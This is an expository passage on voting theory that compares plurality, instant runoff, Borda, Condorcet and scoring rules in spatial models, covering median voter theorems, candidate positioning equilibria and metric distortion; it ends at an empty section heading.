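# Comparing voting rules with candidate positions held fixed

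## Voters, candidates and voting rules on a line

A voting rule is a procedure for turning ballots into a winner. When only two candidates stand, most rules are equivalent to a majority vote. With three or more, the same voters with the same opinions of the candidates can elect different winners under different rules. Voting theory is the study of these differences, and reformers draw on it when they propose replacing one rule with another.

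To judge voting rules, analysts can take the candidates as given and ask whom each rule elects, or they can ask what kind of candidates each rule brings forward. The second approach assumes that people who want to win will choose their platforms with the rule in mind, an idea political science took from the economists Harold Hotelling and Anthony Downs. Many analysts use only the first approach, and whether they can safely ignore the competition for position is disputed. Both approaches usually represent voters and candidates as points on a line.

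### The spatial model

In a spatial model, voters and candidates have positions in a policy space, and voters prefer candidates who are closer to them. The simplest space is the interval from 0 (far left) to 1 (far right). A voter at 0.5 prefers a candidate at 0.4, who is 0.1 away, to one at 0.85, who is 0.35 away. Given the candidates' positions, a voter's position therefore determines how that voter ranks all of them.

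*The Moderating Effect of Instant Runoff Voting* (Tomlinson, Ugander and Kleinberg, 2023) makes the model easy to calculate with by treating the electorate as a continuous distribution, as if there were infinitely many voters. F(x) is the share of voters at or to the left of x. If voters are spread evenly over the interval from 0 to 1 (the uniform case), F(x) = x, so 30 per cent of the electorate lies to the left of 0.3.

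First-choice vote shares then follow from midpoints. Between two neighbouring candidates, the voter exactly halfway is indifferent; everyone to the left of that point prefers the left candidate and everyone to the right prefers the other. So each candidate collects the voters between two midpoints, one shared with the neighbour on the left and one with the neighbour on the right. For a candidate at x with neighbours at w and z, where w < x < z, the share is

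F((x + z)/2) − F((w + x)/2).

The leftmost candidate also gets every voter between their position and 0, and the rightmost gets every voter between theirs and 1. With uniform voters, the formula simplifies to (z − w)/2, half the gap between the two neighbours. This doesn't depend on the candidate's own position, so moving between two fixed neighbours changes which voters support the candidate but not how many.

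The assumption that voters are spread evenly is weaker than it looks. As Tomlinson and colleagues point out, if voters measure their distance to a candidate by the number of other voters in between, the electorate is uniform by construction, and a position of 0.3 means the thirtieth percentile of voters. Other researchers estimate F from surveys. In *Candidate Moderation under Instant Runoff and Condorcet Voting*, McCune, Jones and colleagues (2026) built an electorate for each American state from the Cooperative Election Study, whose respondents place themselves on a seven-step scale from very liberal to very conservative. The typical electorate had three peaks, because few people describe themselves as "somewhat" liberal or conservative.

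The assumption of a single line is harder to defend, though Tomlinson and colleagues cite evidence that American opinion is close to one-dimensional, in that a person's view on taxes predicts their views on guns or abortion fairly well. The basic model also assumes that voters know where every candidate stands, rank all of them and vote sincerely. Real voters often rank only one or two candidates, and McCune and colleagues note that almost all earlier work left this out.

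### The voting rules

Under plurality, each voter names one candidate, and the candidate with the most votes wins. It is the most widely used rule, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods*. Approval voting changes only the ballot, letting each voter mark as many candidates as they like. The candidate with the most marks wins.

The other rules here require voters to rank the candidates. In instant runoff voting (IRV), the candidate with the fewest first places drops out, and each ballot counted for that candidate transfers to the next remaining candidate on it. This repeats until one candidate remains. Americans know IRV as ranked-choice voting. San Francisco has used it since 2004, Maine and Alaska use it for statewide elections, and Australia and Ireland have had it since the early twentieth century. The Coombs rule also eliminates candidates one at a time.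 If nobody has a majority of first places, the candidate whom the most voters rank last drops out, and this repeats until somebody has a majority.

The Borda count gives candidates points according to their place in each voter's ranking. With n candidates, a first place is worth n − 1 points, a second place n − 2, and a last place nothing. A candidate's total equals the number of votes they would receive in separate two-way votes against each rival, added together.

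A Condorcet winner is a candidate who would beat every other candidate in a two-way vote, and a Condorcet method is any rule that elects the Condorcet winner whenever there is one. Some elections have no Condorcet winner. If three voters rank three candidates X-Y-Z, Y-Z-X and Z-X-Y, then X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats X, each by two votes to one. Condorcet methods differ in how they resolve such cycles. Minimax, for example, elects the candidate whose worst two-way defeat is the smallest.

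Borda is not a Condorcet method, although both start from two-way votes. In a Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy example with 21 voters and four candidates, plurality, Condorcet methods and Borda each elect a different candidate from the same ballots. The plurality winner has the most first places, with eight. The Condorcet winner wins all three of her two-way votes (13–8, 11–10 and 14–7). The Borda winner has the highest Borda score, with 44 points to the Condorcet winner's 38. In the eighteenth century, the Marquis de Condorcet and Jean-Charles de Borda began the argument over whether the Condorcet winner or the Borda winner should be elected, and theorists still disagree.

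### Four candidates

Tomlinson and colleagues illustrate their model with four candidates: A at 0.2, B at 0.3, C at 0.4 and D at 0.85. If voters are spread uniformly from 0 to 1, the midpoints between neighbouring candidates, 0.25, 0.35 and 0.625, divide the vote. A gets the voters from 0 to 0.25, B those from 0.25 to 0.35, C those from 0.35 to 0.625 and D the rest. D wins under plurality with the largest share, 0.375.

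The IRV count goes differently:

| Candidate | Position | First count | After B drops out | After A drops out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.30 | – |
| B | 0.3 | 0.10 | – | – |
| C | 0.4 | 0.275 | 0.325 | 0.625 |
| D | 0.85 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.375 |

B has the fewest first-place votes and is eliminated. B's voters are split equally on either side of 0.3, the midpoint between A and C, so A and C each gain 0.05 of the vote. A is now last with 0.30 and is eliminated. All of A's voters prefer C to D, so their ballots go to C, which wins with 0.625.

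D led the first count only because A, B and C split 0.625 of the vote while D had no competitor on the right. In two-way votes, D loses to A (0.525 to 0.475), B (0.575 to 0.425) and C (0.625 to 0.375). Plurality has elected the candidate who would lose to every rival, a defect Borda noticed in the 1780s.

C beats A with 0.70 of the vote, B with 0.65 and D with 0.625, so C is the Condorcet winner. Those shares add up to a Borda score of 1.975 per voter for C, ahead of B on 1.675, D on 1.275 and A on 1.075. The Coombs rule eliminates D first because all voters to the left of position 0.525, who make up 0.525 of the electorate, rank D last. C then has a majority of first places. The result under approval voting depends on how many candidates each voter approves. If each approves only the nearest candidate, D wins, as under plurality. If each approves the nearest two, C wins with approval from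 0.70 of voters.

So every ranked rule here elects C, the candidate nearest the middle of the electorate. That agreement depends on where the voters are. When Tomlinson and colleagues test the same four candidates with an electorate concentrated around the centre, C wins under plurality as well as IRV. With a polarised electorate, plurality elects D and IRV elects A.

A polarised electorate shows why. Suppose F(x) = (2/π) arcsin √x, a distribution that is thinnest at 0.5 and densest near both ends. The first-choice shares are now about 0.333 for A, 0.070 for B, 0.177 for C and 0.420 for D. B goes out first, as before, which raises A to 0.369 and C to 0.211. This time C is last and goes out next, and A beats D by 0.516 to 0.484. Yet C would still have beaten any of the others in a two-way vote, including A by 0.631 to 0.369 and D by 0.580 to 0.420. C is broadly acceptable but has few first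 places, and IRV counts only first places among the remaining candidates. IRV is therefore not a Condorcet method, and neither is plurality.

### Black's median voter theorem

C remained the Condorcet winner when the electorate changed because C was still the candidate closest to the median voter, who has half the electorate on each side. The economist Duncan Black proved in 1948 that, on a line, a majority prefers the median voter's choice to any other. Tomlinson, Ugander and Kleinberg (2025) state in *Exclusion Zones of Instant Runoff Voting* that when voters judge by distance, any Condorcet method elects the candidate closest to the median voter, whatever the distribution of voters. If the distribution is symmetric, the median voter is at 0.5, so the winner is the candidate closest to the centre.

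To prove this, let m be the median voter's position and c the position of the candidate nearest to m. Suppose c is at m or to its left (the other case is a mirror image). Consider a head-to-head vote between the candidate at c and any rival.

- If the rival stands to the left of c, the midpoint between them lies to the left of c and hence of m. Everyone from m rightwards prefers c, and so do the voters between the midpoint and m. Together they are more than half.
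- If the rival stands to the right of c, then m is closer to c than to the rival, so the midpoint lies to the right of m. Everyone from m leftwards prefers c, along with the voters between m and the midpoint. Again they are more than half.

So c wins every two-way vote. A Condorcet winner exists, and every Condorcet method must elect it. (The argument sets aside exact ties and assumes that there are some voters in every stretch of the line.)

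Black assumed only that preferences are single-peaked, which is weaker than assuming that voters always prefer the nearer candidate. Each voter has a favourite point on the line and likes options less the further they lie from it in either direction. This doesn't restrict how a voter ranks options on opposite sides of that point, so a voter may prefer a distant candidate on the left to a closer one on the right. The adapted proof orders the voters by their favourite candidates and takes the middle voter's favourite. At least half the voters have their favourite there or further left, and they all prefer this candidate to anyone further right. The same holds in the other direction. The median voter's favourite is therefore guaranteed to win, but need not be the candidate nearest to that voter.

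Black was writing about committees. A committee with an odd number of members has a single middle member. With an even number, the two middle favourites can tie, and the chair must then decide, as Vlek (2009) explains in *Duncan Black*. Black expected single-peaked preferences on questions such as the legal school-leaving age, where the options are numbers and so have a natural order. Vlek asks how far the theorem applies to candidates, which is a fair question because candidates have no natural numerical order. The spatial model assumes one by giving each candidate a position on a line.

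The theorem's conclusion also does not carry over to elections in which candidates differ in more than one dimension, as Caplin and Nalebuff (1991) observe in *Aggregation and Social Choice*. Majority preferences can then form a cycle, as with X, Y and Z above, leaving no Condorcet winner. Caplin and Nalebuff prove a weaker result for such elections. Under certain conditions on preferences, no challenger can beat the mean voter's favourite policy if displacing it requires 64 per cent of the vote.

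In one dimension, with symmetric voters who judge by distance, the Coombs rule always elects the central candidate, as Condorcet methods do, although it is not a Condorcet method in general. It is little used in political elections, partly because it is very sensitive to ballots that leave candidates unranked.

### Two questions about the same four candidates

All of these results concern candidates who are already in place, an assumption Black made explicitly. An online post, *Original median voter theorem paper, Duncan Black in 1948*, reproduces the passage in which he wrote, "We do not inquire into the genesis of the motions". For votes between candidates, he assumed that "determinate candidates" had already come forward.

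With A, B, C and D fixed in place and voters distributed uniformly, we can calculate that D wins under plurality and C wins under IRV. But the candidates might choose different positions under a different rule. Under IRV, D loses from 0.85 but would win from 0.55, with 0.525 of first choices, and so has a reason to move towards the centre. Under plurality, D already wins, and C has a reason to move. If the others stay put, C can win only from somewhere between 0.6 and 0.75, which is further from the centre than C's current position of 0.4.

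## Hotelling, Downs and equilibria of candidate competition

Suppose C moves from 0.4 to 0.7. C now wins under plurality with 0.275 of the vote, and D's share falls to 0.225. But D can reply by moving to 0.72, which cuts C's share to 0.21 and gives D the lead again with 0.29. Then C has a reason to move again. A positioning equilibrium is a set of positions from which no candidate can gain by moving alone, given the voting rule and the candidates' aims. If analysts could find the equilibrium under each rule, they could compare the winners there without assuming anything about where candidates stand.

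### From shops to parties

The idea comes from a paper about shops, *Stability in Competition* (Hotelling, 1929). Hotelling imagined two sellers of the same good and buyers spread evenly along a line, such as the main street of a town. Each buyer goes to the shop where the price plus the cost of carrying the good home is lower. Hotelling concluded that if one shop has already settled, the other should open right beside it, on the side with the longer stretch of street, because it then stands between its rival and most of the customers.

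This is bad for the customers. Carrying costs are lowest when the shops stand a quarter of the way in from each end, so that nobody carries anything further than a quarter of the street. If the first shop opens at one of those points and the second opens next door, some customers have to go more than half the length of the street.

Hotelling thought the same tendency made cider, shoes, churches and political parties too much alike. Each American party, he wrote, "strives to make its platform as much like the other's as possible". The Democrats had moved towards the Republicans' position on protective tariffs. Committed free-traders would still prefer the Democrats to the Republicans, so the move lost the party few votes and won it voters between the two positions.

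D'Aspremont, Gabszewicz and Thisse (1979) showed in *On Hotelling's "Stability in Competition"* that Hotelling's conclusion does not follow from his own economic model. When two shops are almost side by side, either can take the other's customers with a small price cut, so no pair of prices is stable. Parties don't set prices, so this flaw does not affect the political version of the argument.

Anthony Downs built a theory of democracy on that version in *An Economic Theory of Democracy* (1957). He treats parties as teams that choose policies to win elections, not because they believe in them. He expected two parties to move closer together when opinion has a single peak, but not when voters cluster around two distant peaks, because a party that compromises then risks losing the support of its own side.

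### Why two candidates meet at the median

The standard Hotelling–Downs model makes the following assumptions, most of which Osborne (1995), in *Spatial Models of Political Competition Under Plurality Rule*, lists:

- Two candidates choose positions on a single line, at the same time.
- They care only about office. Each would rather win than tie, and rather tie than lose.
- They know how the voters are distributed.
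- Everybody votes, and votes for the nearer candidate.
- Platforms are binding, so the winner carries out the position announced.

Let m be the median voter's position. Osborne's proof that both candidates end up at m takes four steps.

1. Nobody loses in equilibrium, because a losing candidate could copy the rival's position and tie.
2. So the candidates tie. If they tie from different positions, neither is at m, since a candidate at m beats anyone who stands elsewhere. Either could then win outright by moving to m.
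3. If they share a position other than m, either could again win outright by moving to m.
4. That leaves only both at m. A candidate who leaves m gets less than half the vote and loses, so this is an equilibrium, and there is no other.

Osborne shows that the result still holds if the candidates move in turn. It also holds if they care only about policy, as long as their favourite policies lie on opposite sides of m and they know where m is. A candidate who proposes a policy far from m then loses, and the rival's policy is enacted. But if they care about policy and are unsure where m is, they may choose positions some distance apart.

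Turnout can also affect where candidates converge. According to *Costly Voting in the Hotelling-Downs Model* (2026), how voters weigh the two platforms against each other does not change the outcome if everyone votes. When voting is costly, candidates may converge on a different point. Osborne describes a model by John Ledyard in which they converge on the voters' mean position if voters' dissatisfaction grows with the square of their distance from a candidate.

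Political scientists call both this result and Black's the median voter theorem. Black's theorem is about which candidate a Condorcet method elects when the candidates' positions are fixed, while Downs's conclusion is about the positions two candidates will take if they want office. Two parties that stay far apart are therefore evidence against Downs's conclusion but irrelevant to Black's theorem.

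Under a Condorcet method, if nearness to the median decides the election, any candidate who is about to lose can move to the median and at least tie. If all the candidates tie at some distance from the median, any one of them can win by moving there. So if candidates want to win, the only equilibrium on a line has all of them at the median, however many stand. Under plurality, this is not guaranteed with three or more candidates.

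### Plurality with three or more candidates

Suppose voters are again spread evenly from 0 to 1, each candidate wants as many votes as possible, and candidates at the same point split their votes equally. If three candidates stand at 0.5, each gets a third of the vote. A candidate who moves to 0.49 gets every voter to the left of 0.495, which is nearly half. At any other shared point, a candidate can also gain votes by moving slightly toward the larger side, because at least half the voters are there.

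Three candidates also cannot settle unless they all share one position, because otherwise at least one end of the line-up has a lone candidate, who gains by moving inwards. That candidate keeps the voters on the outside, who have nobody nearer, and wins some from the next candidate as the midpoint between the two shifts. Three candidates therefore have no pure equilibrium, meaning one in which each candidate picks a definite position.

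Four candidates do have one. Both ends of the line-up need at least two candidates, so the four must form two pairs. Put the pairs at 1/4 and 3/4, and everyone gets a quarter of the vote. A member of the left pair who considers moving has these choices:

- just outside 1/4, for slightly less than a quarter;
- anywhere between the pairs, for half the gap between them, which is a quarter again;
- to 3/4, for a third of the right half, or a sixth;
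- beyond 3/4, for less than a quarter.

No member of the left pair gains by moving, and by symmetry the same holds for the right pair. No other spacing of the two pairs is an equilibrium. If the pairs stand at x and y, a member of the left pair can get almost x by moving slightly outwards or (y − x)/2 by moving inwards. These amounts add up to the pair's joint total, so unless they are equal, one exceeds half the total and the candidate moves. Therefore x = (y − x)/2, and by the same argument 1 − y = (y − x)/2, which only x = 1/4 and y = 3/4 satisfy. Four vote-seeking candidates thus occupy the two points where Hotelling would have put shops for the public's benefit, rather than crowding together as he expected extra sellers to do.

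*Nonconvergent Electoral Equilibria under Scoring Rules* (Cahan, McCabe-Dansted and Slinko, 2013) gives a single equilibrium for five candidates, with two at 1/6, one at 1/2 and two at 5/6. With six or more candidates there are infinitely many equilibria, a result that the lecture slides *Electoral Equilibria under Scoring Voting Rules* credit to Eaton and Lipsey (1975).

The equilibria change if candidates care about their margin over rivals rather than their vote share alone. In the five-candidate equilibrium, the candidate in the centre wins with a third of the vote and the other four get a sixth each. One of the pair at position 1/6 could move to 0.4 and still get a sixth of the vote, but the leading rival would then have only 0.283. A candidate who cares about the margin would make that move. Tomlinson, Namjoshi and colleagues (2024, *Replicating Electoral Success*) restate a theorem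 by the political scientist Gary Cox about candidates who try to maximise their margin over the strongest rival, then over the next strongest, and so on. With uniform voters and three or more such candidates, there is no pure equilibrium when their number is odd and exactly one when it is even. Maximising margins therefore removes the only equilibrium with five candidates, and reduces infinitely many to one with six.

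Osborne doubts that maximising votes is a sensible aim. A winning candidate can sometimes gain votes by moving towards one neighbour but lose the election because the move gives so many votes to the other neighbour. He considers candidates who would rather stay out than lose, and finds that with three or more of them, there is no pure equilibrium for almost every distribution of voters.

If k candidates stand, they must all tie, or the losers would have stayed out. Two of them must share the leftmost position, with exactly 1/k of the voters to their left. This fixes the next occupied position, which two candidates can share only if exactly 3/k of the voters lie to its left. Evenly spread voters satisfy that condition, but hardly any other distribution does. If it fails, each remaining position holds one candidate, and the rightmost candidate could move inwards and win. Osborne concludes that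 this extension of Hotelling's model gives "little insight" into contests among several candidates.

If voters desert candidates who seem unable to win, there are too many equilibria instead. Rivière (2003), in *Comparing Electoral Systems*, reports a proof by Roger Myerson and Robert Weber that, with more than two candidates, any policy can win in some plurality equilibrium. A candidate who moves towards the median may lose credibility and therefore votes, and this risk is enough to keep all the candidates where they are. Rivière finds that runoff elections can also produce extreme winners in equilibrium.

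### Cox's condition for scoring rules

Plurality is a scoring rule. Under a scoring rule with m candidates, each voter gives s₁ points to the candidate they rank first, s₂ to the one they rank second, and so on down to sₘ for the last. The Borda count and antiplurality are also scoring rules. Under antiplurality, each voter votes against one candidate, and the candidate with the fewest votes against wins. In 1987, Cox worked out when all m candidates can take the same position in equilibrium under a scoring rule.

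Suppose they all stand at x. Voters have no reason to prefer one to another and rank them at random, so each candidate averages s̄ points per voter, where s̄ is the mean of the m scores. Now one candidate takes a tiny step to the left. The voters to the left of x, who make up a share F(x) of the electorate, rank that candidate first, and everybody else ranks them last. Their points per voter become

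F(x)·s₁ + (1 − F(x))·sₘ.

The step doesn't pay if this is no more than s̄, which rearranges to

F(x) ≤ (s̄ − sₘ)/(s₁ − sₘ).

A longer step only reduces the number of voters who rank the mover first. For a step to the right, the same limit applies to 1 − F(x). So all m candidates can be in equilibrium at x if and only if neither side of x has more than this share of the voters. The two shares add up to 1, so such an equilibrium can exist only if the limit is at least 1/2.

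With three candidates and evenly spread voters, the three rules behave quite differently:

| Rule | Scores | Mean score | Limit on each side | Where all three can rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 1, 0, 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | Nowhere |
| Borda | 2, 1, 0 | 1 | 1/2 | Only at 1/2 |
| Antiplurality | 1, 1, 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 | Anywhere from 1/3 to 2/3 |

For m candidates the limits are 1/m, 1/2 and 1 − 1/m, so the gap between plurality and antiplurality grows with the number of candidates. Plurality rewards only first places, which candidates in a crowd have to share. Under antiplurality only last places count against a candidate, and one who leaves the crowd is ranked last by every voter on the other side.

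Cox left open what happens when the candidates are not all at the same position. Cahan and colleagues study this case for four or more candidates who each want as many points as possible, with voters distributed uniformly. Under Borda, they find no equilibrium of this kind, so the only equilibrium has every candidate at the median.

With four candidates, they find that a spread-out equilibrium is possible only if second and third place earn the same score, and that score is less than halfway from the last-place score to the first-place score. If the scores are 1, b, b and 0, two candidates stand at 1/(4(1 − b)) and the other two at the mirror-image point. The pairs stand at 1/4 and 3/4 when b = 0, which is plurality rule, and at 1/3 and 2/3 when b = 1/4. They move toward the middle as b approaches 1/2.

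But if second place is worth even slightly more than third, there may be no equilibrium. With scores of 1, 0.1, 0 and 0 and the pairs at 1/4 and 3/4, each candidate gets 0.275 points per voter. If one of the left pair moves to 0.7, 25% of voters still rank that candidate first, and another 47.5% now rank the mover second, behind the partner who stayed. The mover's total rises to 0.2975. Cahan and colleagues prove that no other arrangement is an equilibrium either. The same holds for four or more candidates whenever second place is worth between 0 and 1/2 and lower places are worth nothing.

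Other scoring rules can produce no equilibrium or more than one. If five candidates compete and each voter casts two equal votes, there is no equilibrium of any kind. If 20 compete and each voter casts three, the candidates can be in equilibrium in five groups of four or in four groups of five.

### More than one dimension

When two candidates compete on two issues at once, such as taxes and immigration, and voters still prefer the nearer one, there is usually no equivalent of the median position on a single issue. Hotelling saw that each candidate would still gain by moving towards the other, and Osborne agrees. But if both take the same position, and some line through it has more than half the voters on one side, either can win by moving slightly off the line towards that majority. An equilibrium therefore requires a position where every line through it splits the electorate in half, and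 such positions are rare.

If three voters have their ideal policies at the corners of a triangle, a majority can defeat any policy. Every policy lies off at least one side of the triangle, and the two voters whose ideals are at the ends of that side both prefer the point on it that is closest to the policy. Charles Plott showed in 1967 that a policy is unbeatable only if the voters, apart from one whose ideal it is, pair off so that the two members of each pair want to move it in exactly opposite directions. Richard McKelvey proved in 1976 that when no unbeatable policy exists, a series of majority votes can lead from any policy to any other.

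Equilibria do exist if candidates may choose their positions at random. Osborne cites a proof by Gerald Kramer that covers a wide class of cases. In such an equilibrium, each candidate has a range of possible platforms, so a voting rule would have a range of possible winners.

Probabilistic voting restores definite positions by making voters less predictable. In the basic model, a voter switches completely as soon as the other candidate comes slightly closer. Suppose instead that a voter at v chooses the candidate at x over the one at y with probability

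1/2 + k(|y − v|² − |x − v|²),

where k is positive and small enough to keep the result between 0 and 1. When we add this up over all voters, the first candidate's expected vote depends on x only through the sum of the squared distances from x to the voters. That sum is smallest at the voters' mean position, wherever the rival stands. The rival's problem is the same, so both go to the mean, in any number of dimensions. In the triangle, they meet at its centre of gravity.

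The result depends on the formula assumed for voters' behaviour. A different formula can change the positions candidates take in equilibrium or leave them without an equilibrium. Osborne reports the objection that theorists choose these formulas without deriving them from voters' goals, but he still thinks the approach is useful because models with fully rational voters are so hard to solve.

### Candidates at the same point

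Even on a line with uniformly distributed voters, the plurality results depend on how voters divide between candidates who stand at the same point. Tomlinson and colleagues compare two possibilities. Under an equal split, the candidates share all the point's voters equally. Under a left–right split, one of them, picked at random, gets all the voters on the left and another gets all those on the right, as would happen if candidates who aimed for the same position always ended up very slightly apart.

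Suppose three candidates who want above all to win are at 0.5, and one moves to 0.4. The mover gets 0.45 of the vote. If the other two split the remaining votes equally, they get 0.275 each, so the mover wins and the centre is unstable. Under a left–right split, one of them gets the whole right half of the electorate, 0.5, so the mover loses and the centre is stable.

Tomlinson and colleagues find the following pure equilibria for candidates who want first to win and then to improve their margins:

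| Candidates | Equal split | Left–right split |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | None | All at 1/2 |
| 4 | Two at 1/4, two at 3/4 | The same; all at 1/2; or two at x and two at 1 − x, for any x between 1/4 and 1/2 |
| 5 | None | Includes all at 1/2; three at x and two at 1 − x, for any such x; and two at 1/4, one at 1/2, two at 3/4 |

Neither way of splitting the vote is obviously more realistic. Tomlinson and colleagues call conclusions from these equilibria "brittle" and prefer to model candidates who copy earlier winners.

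### Can equilibria rank voting rules?

The argument for leaving equilibria out of a comparison of voting rules is that they are too scarce, too numerous or too fragile to show whom each rule would elect. This argument is convincing for plurality with three or more candidates. Whether an equilibrium exists, and where, depends on whether candidates want to win or to get as many votes as possible, whether voters are sincere, and how candidates at the same position split their support. Analysts have little evidence about any of these. *Equilibria in Large Position-Optimization Games* (2026) guarantees pure equilibria under plurality when there are very many candidates, with at least one at every voter's ideal position. But as the paper notes, this requires far more candidates relative to voters than ordinary elections have.

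That claim does not hold for all voting rules, though. On a line, Condorcet methods have one equilibrium when candidates want to win, and Borda has one when candidates want to maximize their points, at least if voters are uniformly distributed. In both equilibria, all candidates take the median position. But comparing two rules requires a prediction for each, and there is no dependable prediction for plurality, the rule that reformers most often want to replace.

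Equilibrium theorists can answer that it may be enough to know which way a rule pushes candidates, even without knowing exactly where they will end up. *Centripetal and Centrifugal Incentives in Electoral Systems* (Cox, 1990) divides electoral systems into those that mainly draw candidates towards the centre and those that mainly drive them apart. Giving each voter more votes strengthens the pull to the centre, at least where voters can't give several votes to one candidate. Electing fewer representatives per district also strengthens it. *Theoretical comparisons of electoral systems* (Myerson, 1999) uses Cox's limit to measure how strongly a rule encourages candidates to take diverse positions.

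Some equilibrium results rank rules in this way. *Electoral Competition under Best-Worst Voting Rules* (2016) examines rules that let each voter vote for one candidate and against another. If we fix how many candidates share each position and let only the positions vary, plurality produces the most extreme equilibria. This agrees with the four-candidate result of Cahan and colleagues, in which the pairs move inwards as b rises from 0.

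Cox's limit also depends less on how the vote is split than the equilibria themselves do. For candidates who want points, the limit is the same under either split, because candidates who share a position average s̄ points each when their shares are assigned at random, and one who moves away no longer shares with anybody. In the three-candidate example, even under a left–right split, only a candidate who wanted to win would stay at the centre. One who wanted votes would leave, because 0.45 of the vote is more than the average of a third from staying.

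The reply is therefore a good one for questions about incentives, but much weaker for questions about winners. We can use the limit to work out whether a candidate would leave a crowd at a given point, but not where the candidates would go next or which of them would be elected. The limit also applies only to scoring rules, and IRV is not one, so we cannot use it to work out whether replacing plurality with IRV would draw candidates towards the centre.

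## What holding positions fixed means, and the argument for it

An analyst who gives up on equilibria can still take a set of candidates, count the same voters' preferences under two rules and see whether the winner changes. In this fixed-position comparison, the candidates' positions are given or drawn at random, and no candidate moves in response to the rule. The count for A, B, C and D at 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.85 was one example. A single example proves little, because four other positions can give a different answer. Analysts can go beyond single examples in several ways, some of which assume much more about candidates than others.

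### Every set, or the average set

The strongest claims hold for every possible set of candidate positions. Black's theorem about Condorcet methods on a line is one example. Tomlinson and colleagues prove weaker claims of the same form about IRV, using exclusion zones. An exclusion zone is a set of positions such that, if it contains any candidate, it must contain the winner.

A claim about every possible set of candidate positions also covers the set they would choose in equilibrium. It covers candidates who choose their platforms at random, and candidates who never settle, like C and D overtaking each other at 0.7 and 0.72. Nobody has to find an equilibrium first, or know whether one exists.

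Such a claim must allow for candidates who share a position, as they do in most of the plurality equilibria above. In their later paper on exclusion zones, Tomlinson and colleagues assume that no two candidates stand at the same point. They note that this assumption does not affect the zones under IRV, but it does matter under plurality. When voters are spread evenly, a candidate at the very end of the line can beat more central candidates only if some of those central candidates share a position.

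Other claims are about averages. The analyst repeatedly draws a set of candidates at random, counts the votes under both rules and compares the results. Tomlinson and colleagues draw candidates from the same distribution as voters, as if every citizen were equally likely to run. Unlike claims about every set, averages show how often something happens, and an analyst can calculate them where no general theorem exists.

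But an average over random draws doesn't cover equilibrium positions, because the draws hardly ever produce them. If three candidates are drawn uniformly from 0 to 1, the chance that all of them land within 0.05 of the median is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in a thousand. A rule could fail badly in those draws and still have an excellent average, even though those are the only relevant draws if real candidates all head for the median.

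### The worst case: metric distortion

Computer scientists often compare rules by the worst result each can produce. Their measure, metric distortion, treats a candidate's average distance from the voters as a cost. The rule has only the voters' rankings to go on, and many different sets of positions could have produced the same rankings. A rule's distortion is the largest value that

cost of the winner ÷ cost of the best candidate

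can reach, over all elections and all positions consistent with the ballots.

In the four-candidate example, plurality elects D, whose average distance from the voters is 0.3725. That is 1.43 times the average distance for C, which is the lowest at 0.26. The ratio can be much higher. This happens when one candidate is at 0 and the other three are almost exactly at 1. Slightly more than a quarter of the voters are just to the left of 0.5 and vote for the candidate at 0. The rest are at 1 and divide evenly among the other three candidates. The candidate at 0 wins with an average distance of about 0.875, while the average distance for each loser is about 0.125, so the ratio approaches 7. With m candidates, the same construction gives a ratio approaching 2m − 1, which is plurality's distortion.

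No voting rule without randomness can guarantee a ratio below 3. Suppose two voters disagree about two candidates, and the rule elects the first. The ballots are consistent with the winner at 0, the loser at 1, the winner's supporter at 0.5 and the loser's supporter at 1. The voters' distances from the winner then total 1.5, and their distances from the loser total 0.5, which gives a ratio of 3. If the rule elects the second candidate instead, mirroring the positions gives the same ratio.

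Cai, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Voting Rules on the Edge of Optimal Metric Distortion*, recount how researchers eventually found rules that achieve 3. With the help of chance a rule can do better still, and theirs gets to 2.1248, when no rule can get below 2.11264. Anagnostides, Fotakis and Patsilinakos (2021), in *Dimensionality, Coordination, and Robustness in Voting*, give figures for more familiar rules, including Copeland's, a Condorcet method that elects the candidate who wins the most two-way votes:

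| Rule | Distortion with m candidates |
|---|---|
| Best possible without chance | 3 |
| Copeland | 5 |
| IRV | Grows at most in proportion to log m; on a line, stays below a fixed limit |
| Plurality | 2m − 1 |
| Borda | 2m − 1 |

Cai and colleagues defend the measure by arguing that a low figure doesn't depend on any particular model of where people stand. That is an advantage, and the guarantee also covers equilibrium positions. But the figure is only an upper limit, and candidates might never take the positions that reach it. In the example above, if one of the three candidates near 1 withdrew, the other two would each get almost three-eighths of the vote, and the candidate at 0 would lose.

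A worst-case ranking of voting rules can differ greatly from one based on equilibria. Borda's worst-case distortion is as bad as plurality's, but in the Borda equilibrium described earlier, all candidates stand at the median, so they are equally good and the ratio is 1.

### The direct effect and the positioning effect

Changing a country's voting rule can change who wins in two ways. The direct effect is the change in the winner when the same candidates keep the same positions. The positioning effect is the change caused by candidates moving, entering or leaving in response to the new rule. Comparisons that hold positions fixed measure only the direct effect.

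The four candidates can illustrate how the effects combine, using invented numbers. Under plurality, D wins at 0.85, which is 0.35 from the median. If the rule changes to IRV and nobody moves, C wins at 0.4, which is 0.10 from the median. If D then moves to 0.55, D wins at 0.05 from the median. Counted in this order, the new rule brings the winner 0.25 closer to the median, and D's move adds another 0.05.

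If we count the move first, D is at 0.55 with the other three in place, and D has a majority under plurality too. The move alone brings the winner 0.30 closer, and changing the rule afterwards brings the winner no closer.

| | D at 0.85 | D at 0.55 |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | D wins, 0.35 from the median | D wins, 0.05 from the median |
| IRV | C wins, 0.10 from the median | D wins, 0.05 from the median |

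The total is 0.30 either way, but the split between the two effects depends on which is measured first, and either order is valid. D had no reason to leave 0.85 under plurality and moved only because of IRV, so the reform is responsible for the whole 0.30. It is uncertain how much of that came through the count and how much through D's response.

In practice, the order depends on when the analyst does the work. Before a reform, the analyst has the positions candidates took under the old rule, and comparing the two rules at those positions gives 0.25. After the reform, the analyst has the positions candidates took under the new rule. An analyst who recounted the IRV ballots by plurality would then find the same winner, and might conclude that the reform had made no difference.

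The size of the positioning effect also depends on when the candidates stop moving. After D moves to 0.55, C can respond by moving to 0.56. D then has 0.13 of first choices and drops out first, and C wins with 0.57 against B and A. This winner is 0.06 from the median.

The table also shows a limit on theorems that compare two rules on the same candidates, even when they hold for every set. Such a theorem compares cells within a column, but a reform moves the electorate from the top left cell to the bottom right. If we know that one rule never elects a more extreme winner than another from the same set, we know the direction of the direct effect wherever the candidates stand, but not whether candidates will respond by moving outwards. A claim about a single rule that holds for every set still applies after candidates move, as long as its conditions hold at the new positions.

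### The case for leaving strategy out

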